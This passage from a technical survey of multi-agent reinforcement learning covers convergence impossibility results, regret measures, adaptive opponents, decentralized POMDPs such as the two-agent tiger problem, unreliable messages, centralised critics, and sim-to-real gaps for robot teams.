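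One of the two proofs uses three players in a ring, each choosing left or right and wanting to differ from the next player. Player i gets aᵢ for choosing left when the next player chooses right, 1 for choosing right when the next player chooses left, and 0 when the two match. With only two choices, the three players can't all differ from the next one, so in the only equilibrium they randomise. Let xᵢ be the probability that player i chooses left. Player 3 randomises only if both actions give it the same expected payoff, so a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, or x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃). Player 1's equilibrium policy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs, not on its own.

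If all three values of a are 1, everyone chooses left half the time in equilibrium. If a₃ rises to 1.1, player 1's equilibrium probability of choosing left becomes 0.524, while the other two stay at 0.5. A convergent rule must leave all three players at rest at these probabilities. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so under an uncoupled rule player 1 must also stay at 0.524 in the original game, where it should return to 0.5. The same argument works for every value of a₃ close to 1. So when the other two are at 0.5, player 1 never corrects a small error of its own, and by symmetry the same is true of players 2 and 3.

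The proof of this uses the Jacobian matrix, whose entries are the responses of each player's rate of change to a small shift in each player's policy. The diagonal entries, which are the responses to a player's own shift, are all zero, so their sum, the trace, is zero. The trace also equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, whose real parts are the rates at which small displacements grow (if positive) or shrink (if negative). A stable equilibrium needs all three real parts to be negative, which is impossible because they add up to zero.

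*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) restates this proof and attributes the obstacle to missing information. A player can't distinguish its own game from nearby games in which its equilibrium policy is slightly different.

Randomness and memory can make up for some of this. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, showed that rules that choose actions partly at random can always reach a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, in every game that has one, provided players remember the last two rounds. Remembering only the last round is not enough. In their rule, a player repeats its action if everyone did the same thing in both of the last two rounds and its own action was a best reply to the others. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Play can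 therefore settle only at a pure equilibrium, where every player's action is a best reply to the others.

On average, two robots using this rule at the doorway need ten meetings to settle and collide 2.5 times in the process. The rule is a random search, so it slows down quickly as the number of players grows. Ten players with two actions each and a single pure equilibrium would need about a million rounds.

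### Rules that may use everyone's payoffs

Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that rules be uncoupled. Their theorem covers any rule in which the current policies determine the next ones continuously, without randomness or memory. They use a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed, six-sided ring. The set of all possible pairs of policies is a solid body with no hole. No continuous motion can bring all of that body onto the ring, so from some starting policies the rule does not converge to an equilibrium.

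This result depends on a strict definition of convergence, given in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026). Under this definition, some quantity must fall whenever the players are not at an equilibrium, like the height of a ball rolling downhill. Every Nash equilibrium must be a resting point, and the quantity must be equal at all equilibria that are connected to each other, which here means the whole ring.

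If convergence means only that play ends at some equilibrium from every starting point, it can be guaranteed by picking one equilibrium and having all players head straight for it. This rule fails the strict definition because players who start near another part of the ring move away from that part. The ring also depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, which almost any small change would destroy. However, Milionis and colleagues proved a similar result for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. That result holds for a range of games close to the original, with ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1.

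Heading straight for an equilibrium is hardly learning, since someone has to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues proved that a quick way to compute the direction of travel in any game would also give a quick way to find Nash equilibria in all two-player games. The equilibrium lies on the line in that direction, and they give a fast method for finding an equilibrium on a known line. Finding equilibria that quickly would mean P = PPAD, an equality between two classes of problems that computer scientists widely believe to be false but have not disproved, so there is probably no quick way to compute the direction in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any convergent rule whose steps are quick to compute would also imply P = PPAD. The conjecture is open, and they give reasons to think that the usual style of proof can't settle it.

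### How long it takes to find an equilibrium

Even a rule that converges may take too long to do so. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, derived minimum convergence times by counting the bits that players must exchange. Each player initially knows only its own payoffs and communicates through its actions. A player with two actions can reveal at most one bit per round, so n such players can reveal at most n bits per round.

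For pure equilibria, the proof divides the players into two halves, each with its own secret list of joint actions. Everyone in a half gets a payoff of 2 if the joint action is on that half's list. If it isn't, two members of that half play matching pennies, and one of them can always gain by switching. A joint action is therefore a pure equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists. Any procedure that finds a pure equilibrium, or establishes that there is none, also determines whether the lists overlap. In the worst case, this requires communicating as many bits as there are joint actions, which is 2ⁿ for n players with two actions each. If each player reveals one bit per round and each round takes a second, twenty players would need at least 14 hours, thirty more than a year, and forty about 870 years.

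The bound is on the number of messages players must exchange, so faster computers wouldn't help. It doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Hart and Mansour also proved an exponential bound for equilibria in which players randomise. Babichenko and Rubinstein's *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) extended the result to approximate equilibria and to learning rules that use randomness. The number of rounds still grows exponentially with the number of players, even if a small fixed share of them is allowed to play badly. For two players with N actions each, Göös and Rubinstein's *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) showed that the players must exchange close to N² bits, nearly as much as sending one player's whole payoff table.

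These bounds come from games in which any player's payoff can depend on what all the others do. With twenty players and two actions each, each player's payoff table has more than a million entries. Many real systems are simpler. If a robot's reward depends only on its own action and those of four neighbours, its table has 32 entries, and the makers of a hundred such robots could publish all the payoffs in 3,200 numbers. The exponential bound would not apply, although the makers would have to be willing to disclose the payoffs honestly.

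### What low regret guarantees

Players can reach weaker kinds of equilibrium much faster by keeping their regret low. Theorists call the regret defined earlier for bandit problems external regret. Over T rounds, with everyone else's actions taken as they were, it is:

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ,ₜ) − Σₜ uᵢ(aᵢ,ₜ, a₋ᵢ,ₜ)

A learning rule has low regret if the average R(T)/T falls to zero or below, whatever the other players do. In multiplicative weights, for example, a player keeps a weight for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player raises the weights of the actions that would have done well. These adjustments have to be small enough to guarantee low regret.

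If all players have low regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions a, such that no player could do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action:

E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every action a′ᵢ

This is because, if the distribution weights each joint action by how often it has occurred so far, the most a player could gain by committing to one action is exactly that player's average regret, which is falling to zero.

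The traffic light at the doorway produces a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter because a player must not gain by deviating even after seeing its own signal. With only two actions, the two definitions are equivalent. Low-regret methods adapted to this stricter condition are also fast. By the formula in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013), going from 20 players to 40 roughly doubles the bound on the communication needed for an approximate correlated equilibrium. The same increase in players raises Hart and Mansour's minimum number of rounds for a pure Nash equilibrium by a factor of more than 500,000.

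Low regret rules out some bad behaviour, such as that of the doorway robots that alternated between going 0% and 33% of the time. They lost 0.44 per meeting on average, when they would have lost nothing by always waiting. But low regret does not rule out collisions. Suppose that in every 21 meetings, each robot goes alone ten times and they collide once. Each robot's average reward is then (10 − 10)/21 = 0, which is no worse than always waiting and much better than always going. One collision in 21 meetings is the highest rate that low regret permits in the long run, and nearly six times the rate in the random Nash equilibrium.

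In two-player zero-sum games the guarantee is stronger, because each player's average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the players' policies circle the equilibrium, and their average over a full circle is the equilibrium itself. The policies may never settle, and Milionis and colleagues cite cases in which they move chaotically while their averages converge. This matters for deployment because a robot acts on its current policy rather than its average one.

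### Games in which play settles

In potential games, play itself can settle. A potential game has a single function Φ, the potential. Whenever one player alone changes its action, Φ changes by exactly that player's gain or loss. If a team shares one reward, Φ is that reward. The doorway is also a potential game, with Φ = 0 if both robots wait, 1 if one goes and −9 if both go. When players take turns improving their own payoffs, every change raises Φ. Because Φ has finitely many values, the players must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium. This is why the doorway robots settled when they learned in turn.

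Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can converge in zero-sum games, potential games and some other special families of games. This is consistent with their theorem, because a player who knows that a game belongs to such a family also knows something about the others' payoffs.

Potential games are very rare among games with randomly drawn preferences, but Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, found that convergence is common without a potential. They considered games with no ties and at least one pure equilibrium. In all but a small fraction of these, players can get from any joint action that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium by switching to best replies one at a time. An uncoupled rule is then certain to reach a pure equilibrium eventually. Under this rule, each player in each round switches to its best reply with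 some fixed probability and otherwise repeats its last action. If this probability is one half, two doorway robots that start by both waiting need two further meetings on average to reach an equilibrium.

The exceptions become exponentially rarer as the number of players grows, if each player has few actions. The result does not establish how long convergence takes. Real payoffs aren't random draws, so the share of random games that converge is not the probability that a particular fleet of robots will converge.

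### Opponents that react

External regret holds the other players' actions fixed, so it can be zero despite a large loss when an opponent reacts to the learner. Suppose robot B waits in its first meeting with robot A, and in every later meeting does the opposite of what A did in the first. If A cautiously waits in the first meeting, B goes in all the later ones, and A's best choice is to keep waiting, for a reward of 0. A's external regret is zero, because going would have caused a collision in every later meeting. But if A had gone from the start, B would have kept giving way, and A would have earned 1 every time. After 1,000 meetings, A has earned 1,000 points less than it could have, and it can no longer change B's behaviour.

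Policy regret counts this loss. Let πₜ be the learner's policy in episode t (one run of the game), and let fₜ be the opponent's response to all the learner's policies so far. The opponent's actual policy is then μₜ = fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ). With V for the learner's expected return, the two measures are:

External regret = max over π of Σₜ [V(π, μₜ) − V(πₜ, μₜ)]

Policy regret = max over π of Σₜ [V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − V(πₜ, μₜ)]

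Policy regret differs only in the first term, which uses the response the opponent would have made if the learner had followed π all along.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) proved in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* that no learner can avoid this problem in general. For any learner, they take the policy it is most likely to use in its first episode, then choose a game and an opponent based on that policy. If the learner starts with it, the opponent limits the learner's return from then on, but would have allowed a higher return after any other start. The learner's policy regret then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while its external regret is zero.

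They then asked which limits on the opponent make learning possible again.

| Opponent | What the learner faces |
|---|---|
| Remembers every episode | Policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, T |
| Remembers a limited number of episodes, but can change how it responds | Learning can take exponentially many episodes |
| Limited memory and a fixed way of responding | The learner may have to try every policy |
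| Limited memory, a fixed way of responding, and similar responses to similar behaviour | Policy regret can be held to about √T, so the average loss per episode falls to zero |

Trying every policy is rarely practical, because even a task with ten states, two actions and five steps has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about a thousand trillion. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's final condition, which they call consistency, applies when two of the learner's policies agree in a particular state at a particular step. It requires the opponent to respond to both policies in the same way in that state and step. For example, robot B's behaviour at the doorway may depend on how A behaves at the doorway, but not on how A parks. The learner can then study the opponent's responses state by state, without testing every combination.

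If the opponent remembers m episodes, the learner must also change policy rarely. The learner first plays each new policy for m − 1 episodes and ignores the results, so that the opponent remembers only that policy when measurement starts. The learner must know an upper limit on m and search an exponentially large set of policies, so the method shows what is possible in principle but is impractical for large problems.

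A frozen language model that sees only a log of its last 50 encounters roughly meets the first two conditions, since its memory is limited and its weights don't change, but nothing guarantees that it is consistent. An opponent that keeps training may not meet even the first two, because its weights can depend on every past encounter and how it responds changes with each update.

### Worst cases and useful systems

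Most of these negative results show that every learning rule of a certain kind fails in at least one game or against at least one opponent. They don't show how common such failures are in warehouses, roads or markets, where the payoffs have more structure and the designer can often influence them.

A system can also be useful without converging. Learners with low regret do nearly as well as their best fixed action would have done against the same play by their opponents, whether or not anyone's behavior converges. Learners can also converge to a bad result, such as the random equilibrium in the doorway example.

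The convergence theorems also don't limit the harm that players do before they settle. The two-round search rule is certain to reach a pure equilibrium at the doorway, but on average a quarter of the meetings before then are collisions.

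## Partial observability: acting on different private information

Most of the theorems above assume that every player sees what the others did in each round. Deployed robots usually see less, and each sees something different, so a team can fail even when its members share a goal and have stopped learning.

### One reward, several views

The standard model of such a team is the Dec-POMDP. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) defines it with the states, actions and transition function of a Markov game, but a single reward R(s, a) for the whole team. An observation function O(o | a, s′) gives the probability of each joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) after the joint action a has led to the state s′. Agent i receives only its own part, oᵢ. It doesn't observe its teammates' actions or, by assumption, the reward while it is acting.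 Its policy maps its history (oᵢ,₀, aᵢ,₀, oᵢ,₁, …, oᵢ,ₜ) to an action.

If each agent has its own reward function Rᵢ, the model becomes a partially observable Markov game. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) lists this as the counterpart for competitive and mixed settings. Agents with separate rewards may have a reason to deceive each other, unlike teammates that share a single reward.

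With only one agent, there is a neat way to handle missing information. The agent keeps a belief b(s), the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed, and updates it after every step:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The belief holds everything in the history that matters for later decisions, so the agent can forget the rest. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that a team can't maintain such a belief while acting, because updating it requires every agent's actions and observations. Each agent has to estimate both the state and what its teammates have observed, since their observations determine what they will do. But their actions also depend on their estimates of what it has observed, and so on without end.

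A Dec-POMDP avoids this regress by having one planner choose all the policies in advance. Each agent then knows how its teammates respond to every history, so it only has to consider which histories they may have had. Robots from different makers have no common planner, so they still face this regress.

### Two agents and a tiger

The usual test problem has two agents and two doors, with a tiger behind one door and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. When both listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with 85% probability. According to *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014), when either agent opens a door, both hear a random sound that carries no information, and the tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and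 Wray list the standard payoffs in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026).

| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |
| Both listen | −2 |

Suppose each agent listens once and then opens the door away from the sound. Both hear correctly with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, both mishear with probability 0.0225, and they hear different things with probability 0.255. The expected reward for opening is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 ≈ −12.2.

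Suppose they can tell each other what they heard, and open a door only if they agree. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time, so each opening earns an average reward of about 17.9. When they disagree, the two sounds cancel out and they listen again, which lowers their reward by 2. They listen an average of 1.34 times per opening.

The two agents would also do well if both acted on A's hearing and ignored B's. They would always open the same door and earn 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 per opening. This is almost 22 points more than they earn when each acts on its own hearing, even though it uses only half the information. Most of the loss therefore comes from acting on different information. After hearing the tiger on the left, A is 85% sure where the tiger is, but only 74.5% sure that B heard the same thing.

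If the agents can't communicate at all, each can listen twice and open a door only after hearing the same side both times. This gives an expected reward of about 9.2 at the third step, or 5.2 in total after subtracting the penalties for listening.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

A deterministic policy for the tiger problem assigns one of three actions to every sequence of sounds an agent might have heard. Over three steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such sequences, so each agent has 3⁷ = 2,187 policies. Over four steps there are 15 sequences, so each agent has about 14 million policies, and there are about 200 trillion pairs of policies. In general, the number of policies over h steps for an agent with |A| actions and |O| observations is |A| raised to the power (|O|ʰ − 1)/(|O| − 1). For the tiger problem at ten steps, this number has 489 digits.

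A good algorithm doesn't have to try every pair of policies. Al-Husseini and colleagues report that when the agents couldn't communicate, an existing search method found the best pair in 1 second for eight steps, 6 seconds for nine and 271 seconds for ten. When the agents shared all their information, ten steps took less than a second.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, asked whether some algorithm could be fast in every case. They studied the problem of deciding whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that reaches a target total reward on average over a given number of steps, where there are fewer steps than states. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed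 solution in exponential time.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a team task. The puzzle is to decide whether a few types of square tile can fill a square grid of a given width without breaking rules about which types may be neighbours. The width is written in binary, so a short description can specify a huge grid. Thirty digits are enough for a grid a billion squares wide.

In the team task, the environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its own position. The team scores 0 if the two answers satisfy the rules for identical, adjacent and corner positions, and −1 otherwise. Neither agent knows the other's position, so each answer has to be compatible with the partner's answer for every position the partner might have. The agents can be certain of scoring 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, meaning a complete, legal tiling,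 and both follow the same one. If they could share their positions, they would only have to name two compatible tiles.

This result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption, unlike the results on computing equilibria that assume P ≠ PPAD. Some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and all of them belong to NEXP, so a NEXP-complete problem can't have one either. The single-agent version of the planning problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody has proved that PSPACE problems need more than polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues also expect the team problem to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, but that depends on an unproved assumption.

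The theorem concerns exact answers in the worst case, and some restricted problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the complexity falls to NP-complete if no agent affects another's movements or observations and the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. Robots working in separate rooms might meet these conditions, but robots that share a doorway don't, because one can block the other.

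### A changed world or a changed partner

Private information also makes non-stationarity harder to diagnose. Al-Husseini and colleagues note that in the tiger problem, an agent that is listening doesn't find out when its partner opens a door. Suppose A listens five times and hears left, left, left, right, right. If B was listening throughout, the tiger is on the left with probability 85%. If B opened a door at the third step, the first three sounds are irrelevant, and the last two imply that the tiger is on the right with probability 97%. Which door A should open depends on what it believes about B's policy. If B has changed its policy without A's knowledge, A may confidently open the wrong door.

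Here the sounds contain some evidence, since they are about 8.5 times as likely if B opened a door at the third step. Sometimes an agent's observations contain no such evidence. Suppose a doorway robot has only a bump sensor and loses 10 whenever it hits something. It used to hit something in 5% of its attempts, and now does so in 20%. One explanation is that its partner now goes 20% of the time. Another is that the partner still goes 5% of the time, but the door has developed a fault and swings shut in 3 out of 19 of the remaining attempts, which also gives 5% + 95% × 3/19 = 20%.

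If the bumps are independent from one meeting to the next, both explanations give every possible record the same probability, so the robot cannot tell them apart by collecting more data of this kind. It can estimate only Pᵢ, the transition rule averaged over the partner's policy, and many combinations of rule and policy have the same average.

Under either explanation, going is now worth −1.2, so the robot should wait for now. The next step depends on the cause, because a faulty door needs a mechanic, whereas a partner that is still learning may give way if the robot keeps going. The robot could test this by going every time for a while. If the cause is a partner that is still learning, the bumps should stop, while a faulty door would keep the bump rate above 15%. The robot loses 10 points for each bump during the test, and the test fails if the partner's policy is frozen, because the bumps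 then continue under both explanations. A sensor that shows whether the doorway is occupied would identify the cause with a much smaller loss of points.

### Memory, beliefs and guesses about partners

The simplest remedy is to give an agent a memory, usually a recurrent network. *R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* (Wang, Everett and How, 2019) tested where the memory is needed. Two agents had to reach a goal at the same time, starting from different distances. Each knew its own position and the goal's, and learned the other's position only when the other sent it. Together they could send 20 messages over about 100 steps. Agents with no memory, or with memory only in the actor (the part that chooses actions), didn't even learn to move towards the goal. Agents whose critic had a memory learned the task.

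*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) helps explain this with a single-agent control problem simple enough to solve exactly. It separates the loss from having no memory from the further loss caused by learning. An actor and critic without memory settled on a policy that reacted fifteen times as strongly to its observations as the best memoryless policy and had a 35% higher control cost. The critic's mathematical form could express the true values, but its estimates were wrong because they had to be based on the current observation alone.

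Delay increases the memory an agent needs. *CALF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning over networks, reviews the standard method, which turns a problem with a fixed delay of k steps into an ordinary one by adding the last k actions or observations to the state. With three actions, a delay of five steps multiplies the number of states by 3⁵ = 243, and a delay of ten steps by 59,049. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid this growth. If the delay varies at random, the best policy needs the full history. *CALF* also reports that earlier studies consistently found that delay severely harms policies trained without it, and that training under delay makes policies more robust.

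Agents can also pool their beliefs. *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (2025) proves that this can bring their performance close to what they would achieve with full observability, provided the hidden state changes slowly. This condition matters in the tiger problem, where an old report is as good as a new one while everyone listens and the tiger stays put, but becomes worthless once somebody opens a door. A false report also has a lasting effect. If A receives a reversed report and trusts it as much as its own hearing, it needs two extra correct reports to reach the belief that a true report would have given it.

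An agent that can't receive reports can try to infer what its partner is doing. Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, trained two robot arms to lift an object together without exchanging their actions. Each arm's policy used only that arm's joint angles, while a small network estimated the other arm's action for the critic. In simulation, the arms did about as well as a pair trained as a single system. The team then ran the policies on real arms.

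Estimating the partner's actions avoids delayed or lost action messages, but the partial observability here is mild because each critic still received the joint angles of both arms. The estimating network learned to raise the critic's score rather than to match the partner's recorded actions, so it learned what a helpful partner would do. That may be a good guess for a teammate with the same reward, but it gives the agent no way to notice that its partner has changed.

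### Messages that are late, lost or false

When agents communicate, designers can specify the messages or let the agents learn what to send. The tiger problem illustrates how unreliable messages can lower the reward. Suppose both agents have listened once, and B's report always reaches A correctly. Each agent opens a door if the report it receives matches what it heard, and otherwise listens again. The table shows the expected reward at that step for different faults in A's report to B.

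| A's report to B | Expected team reward |
|---|---|
| True and on time | 12.8 |
| Lost, so B listens again | 3.7 |
| Out of date, but B treats it as new | 2.7 |
| Reversed | −7.5 |

An out-of-date report here is one from before an agent last opened a door, so it matches what A last heard only half the time. It is worse than no report because it sometimes leads B to open a door alone when the agents have heard conflicting things. If B knows that the report will be one step late and nobody has opened a door, the agents can wait for it, which reduces their reward by 2.

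*Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on these comparisons. The method scores a late message by how much better the agent does with it than with no message, minus a penalty for how differently the agent would have acted on an up-to-date message. In the table, the out-of-date report has a gain of 2.7 − 3.7 = −1, so B would do better to ignore it.

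They also prove a bound on the return that an agent loses to delay. If rewards lie between −R and R, the loss is at most:

(2R / (1 − γ)) · E[Σₜ γᵗ √(Δₜ / 2)]

Here Δₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities after a late message differ from those after a timely one. A late message that leaves these probabilities unchanged adds nothing to the bound. But the bound is loose. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a shift of 10 percentage points at every step already gives a bound of at least 20, the largest possible difference between any two returns. The bound is more useful as a guide for designing a method than as a guarantee.

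In this method, an agent requests a message only when it predicts a positive score. The sender includes a forecast of its own future observations so that the message is still useful when it arrives. In simulated navigation, pursuit and StarCraft tasks with random delays up to a fixed limit, the method performed better on average than the other communication methods tested. During training, however, the critics could compare each late message with the up-to-date information, which an agent learning in the field would not have.

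Al-Husseini and colleagues studied lost information by computing the best possible returns instead of training agents. In their version of the tiger problem, the agents share their full histories with probability 75% whenever both listen. Over ten steps, the best return was 15.2 with no sharing, 34.7 with this unreliable sharing and 60.5 with full sharing. (The paper gives the hearing accuracy as 75%, but a return of 60.5 is impossible at that accuracy and fits the standard 85%.) Losing a quarter of the opportunities to share removed more than half of the benefit of sharing, even though the agents' policies were optimal for that level of reliability.

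Other tasks were less sensitive. In a simulated sea rescue, an aircraft and a boat had to pick up a patient together, and could share information only when one had arrived at a site and the other was one square away. Over seven steps they scored 6.36, compared with 6.62 with full sharing and 3.27 with none. In a firefighting task, full sharing improved the return over five steps only from −7.07 to −6.98. Losing many messages can therefore do little harm if the important ones get through, or if the task depends little on communication.

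*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes several ways to prepare learned communication for such faults. Designers can drop messages at random during training, store earlier messages to fill gaps, or let agents learn how long to wait for a reply. The paper finds that these methods mostly address specific scenarios. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) adds that earlier studies assumed delays were known and predefined, and that most studies of multi-agent communication have been done only in simulation. A real network may slow down because the agents are sending more, which a fixed delay in a simulator would not reproduce.

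Another option is to train agents to do without messages. The survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which agents first learn to cooperate with messages, which are then gradually removed during training. By the end, the agents coordinate through signals in each other's behaviour, with comparable performance. Delayed or falsified messages are then no longer a risk. However, the agents must be able to affect what their teammates observe, and they rely on teammates behaving as they did in training.

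None of these methods ensures that messages are true. In a team with one shared reward, false messages come from faults or intruders. If agents have separate rewards, an agent can also send false messages because it gains from them. In the doorway example, a robot that always announces "I am going" earns 1 each time it meets a robot that acts on the message, and the other robot earns nothing.

### Critics that receive the hidden state

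In centralised training, a simulator can give the critic the true state, even though the policies will never receive it. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual argument for this, which is that extra information makes the critic easier to train, and averaging over what the other agents might do makes the policy updates less erratic.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a critic that receives only the state can bias these updates, and that the bias can be arbitrarily large. In the tiger problem, for example, the state records where the tiger is but not what any agent has heard. Listening leaves the state unchanged, so the critic assigns the same value before and after it, and its estimates reflect only the penalty of 2 for listening. Updates based on this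 critic can train the agents to stop listening, even though they can't do well without it.

Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that receives both the state and the agents' histories. Such a critic is unbiased because it can distinguish an agent that has heard the tiger twice from one that has heard nothing. Its updates have greater variance, but in their experiments this drawback was usually worth accepting. They also found that, among critics that use only histories, one given every agent's history produces the same average update as one given a single agent's. A centralised critic therefore doesn't solve the team's coordination problems by itself.

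The choice of critic made no significant difference on most of the popular benchmarks they tried. They attribute this to the benchmarks, many of which hide very little from the agents. A good result on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the training method will work where agents have to look for information.

Newer work partly disagrees with them about variance. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) studies teams in which the designer controls only some of the members. It proves that the critic can also use the histories of the uncontrolled teammates without biasing the updates, and finds in experiments that this generally helps. The explanation, part of which is still conjecture, is that the extra information can reduce variance because the update subtracts the critic's estimate from the observed return as a baseline, and a better-informed baseline removes more of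 the noise.

Late or false messages cannot affect the critic once the designer discards it, but if the agents keep learning in the field, faults in their messages also enter the critic's training data.

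## What a simulator of several agents leaves out

Designers can add late and lost messages to a simulator once they know about them, but the simulation-to-reality gap comes from whatever they haven't added. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* defines the gap for a policy π as G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π), where ψₛ and ψᵣ are the same measure of success in the simulator and in reality. With several agents, the gap can come from errors in how the simulator models physics, timing, or the other agents' behavior.

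### Physics, timing and behaviour

Physics errors concern things like friction, motor strength and sensor noise. They mostly belong to a single machine. An engineer who measures the grip of one robot's wheels can correct the model for every robot of that make, and adding a tenth robot makes the other nine no harder to model. (There are exceptions, such as drones that fly through each other's downwash.)

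Timing errors involve at least two agents. If two robots learn to take turns going through a doorway, with A passing in odd-numbered seconds and B in even-numbered ones, they never collide in a lockstep simulator. But if A needs 1.2 seconds to get through in the real world, B drives into it, even though both robots follow their policies exactly. The problem grows with team size. If each robot finishes its action within the step 95% of the time, independently of the others, two robots both finish in 90% of steps, ten all finish in 60%, and twenty in 36%.

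A simulator with perfect physics can still get Pᵢ, the transition rule that agent i experiences, wrong, because Pᵢ depends on the other agents' policies. If the simulated partner at the doorway goes 5% of the time and the real one goes 20%, a policy of always going earns 0.45 per meeting in the simulator and −1.2 in reality. Errors also become more likely as the number of agents grows. A model that predicts each agent's next action correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all nine of a robot's partners right in 63% of steps. In practice the errors aren't independent, because each agent reacts to the others, and one wrong prediction changes the situation for everyone.

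### Robots that finish at different times

*Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, by Rui Zhao and colleagues at Tencent, measures how robots trained in lockstep perform when their timing is uneven. The robots are cars that carry hollow blocks and folding ramps, and they find their position with a camera that reads printed markers. In the cooperative task, the cars build the letters "TPX". In the competitive task, two teams each try to build a two-storey structure, but there is one block too few, so only one team can finish.

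Each car chooses among eleven actions, such as moving one square, turning, or lifting a block. Hand-written rules exclude impossible or unhelpful actions, which speeds up training considerably. On the real floor, each car finishes its current action before accepting a new one, so the cars no longer start their actions together. The same joint action from the same state can therefore lead to a different next state, which may never have occurred in training.

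The team's more realistic simulator, which has asynchronous timing and continuous motion, is too slow for training, so they use it for testing and for a remedy they call out-of-distribution state initialisation. They first train a policy in the lockstep simulator, then record three runs of it in the realistic one. They cut each run into five segments and retrain the policy in the lockstep simulator, using the first state of each segment as a starting point. The cars still don't experience uneven timing during training, but they practise recovering from the situations it produces.

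They also tried randomisation, replacing 30% of the cars' actions with "stop" to imitate actions that fail. The table gives the success rates.

| Training method | Building, training simulator | Building, realistic simulator | Competition, training simulator | Competition, realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 46.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| Randomisation | 90.0% | 50.0% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
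| Restarts from recorded states | 98.5% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 53.3% |
| Both | 99.4% | 76.7% | 72.1% | 66.7% |

Each figure for the realistic simulator comes from 30 episodes, ten for each of three policies trained from different random seeds. On the building task, the two remedies together raised the number of successes from 14 to 23. Randomisation alone added one success on each task, which is no evidence that it helps. The random seed also made a large difference. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the three policies with standard training succeeded at building in 2, 5 and 7 of their ten episodes, and the three with both remedies in 7, 8 and 8.

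The competitive figures add the two teams' win rates together, so a game counts as a success if either team finishes. A team that became better at obstructing its opponent could therefore lower the score even if nothing went wrong in the transfer.

The table compares two simulators. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between them the simulation-to-reality gap "for simplicity", but they give no success rates for the physical cars. They say only that policies deployed directly on those cars had a relatively low success rate and that strategies from the simulator reappeared. In one case, a car drove into the other team's area and raised a block to get in its way. The realistic simulator also differs from the training simulator in more than timing, so uneven timing may not account for the whole drop from 96.9% to 46.7%. Zhao and colleagues recorded the states in the same simulator they then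 used for testing, so the physical cars could well end up in states that the retrained policy did not encounter in training.

### Randomising what the designer doesn't know

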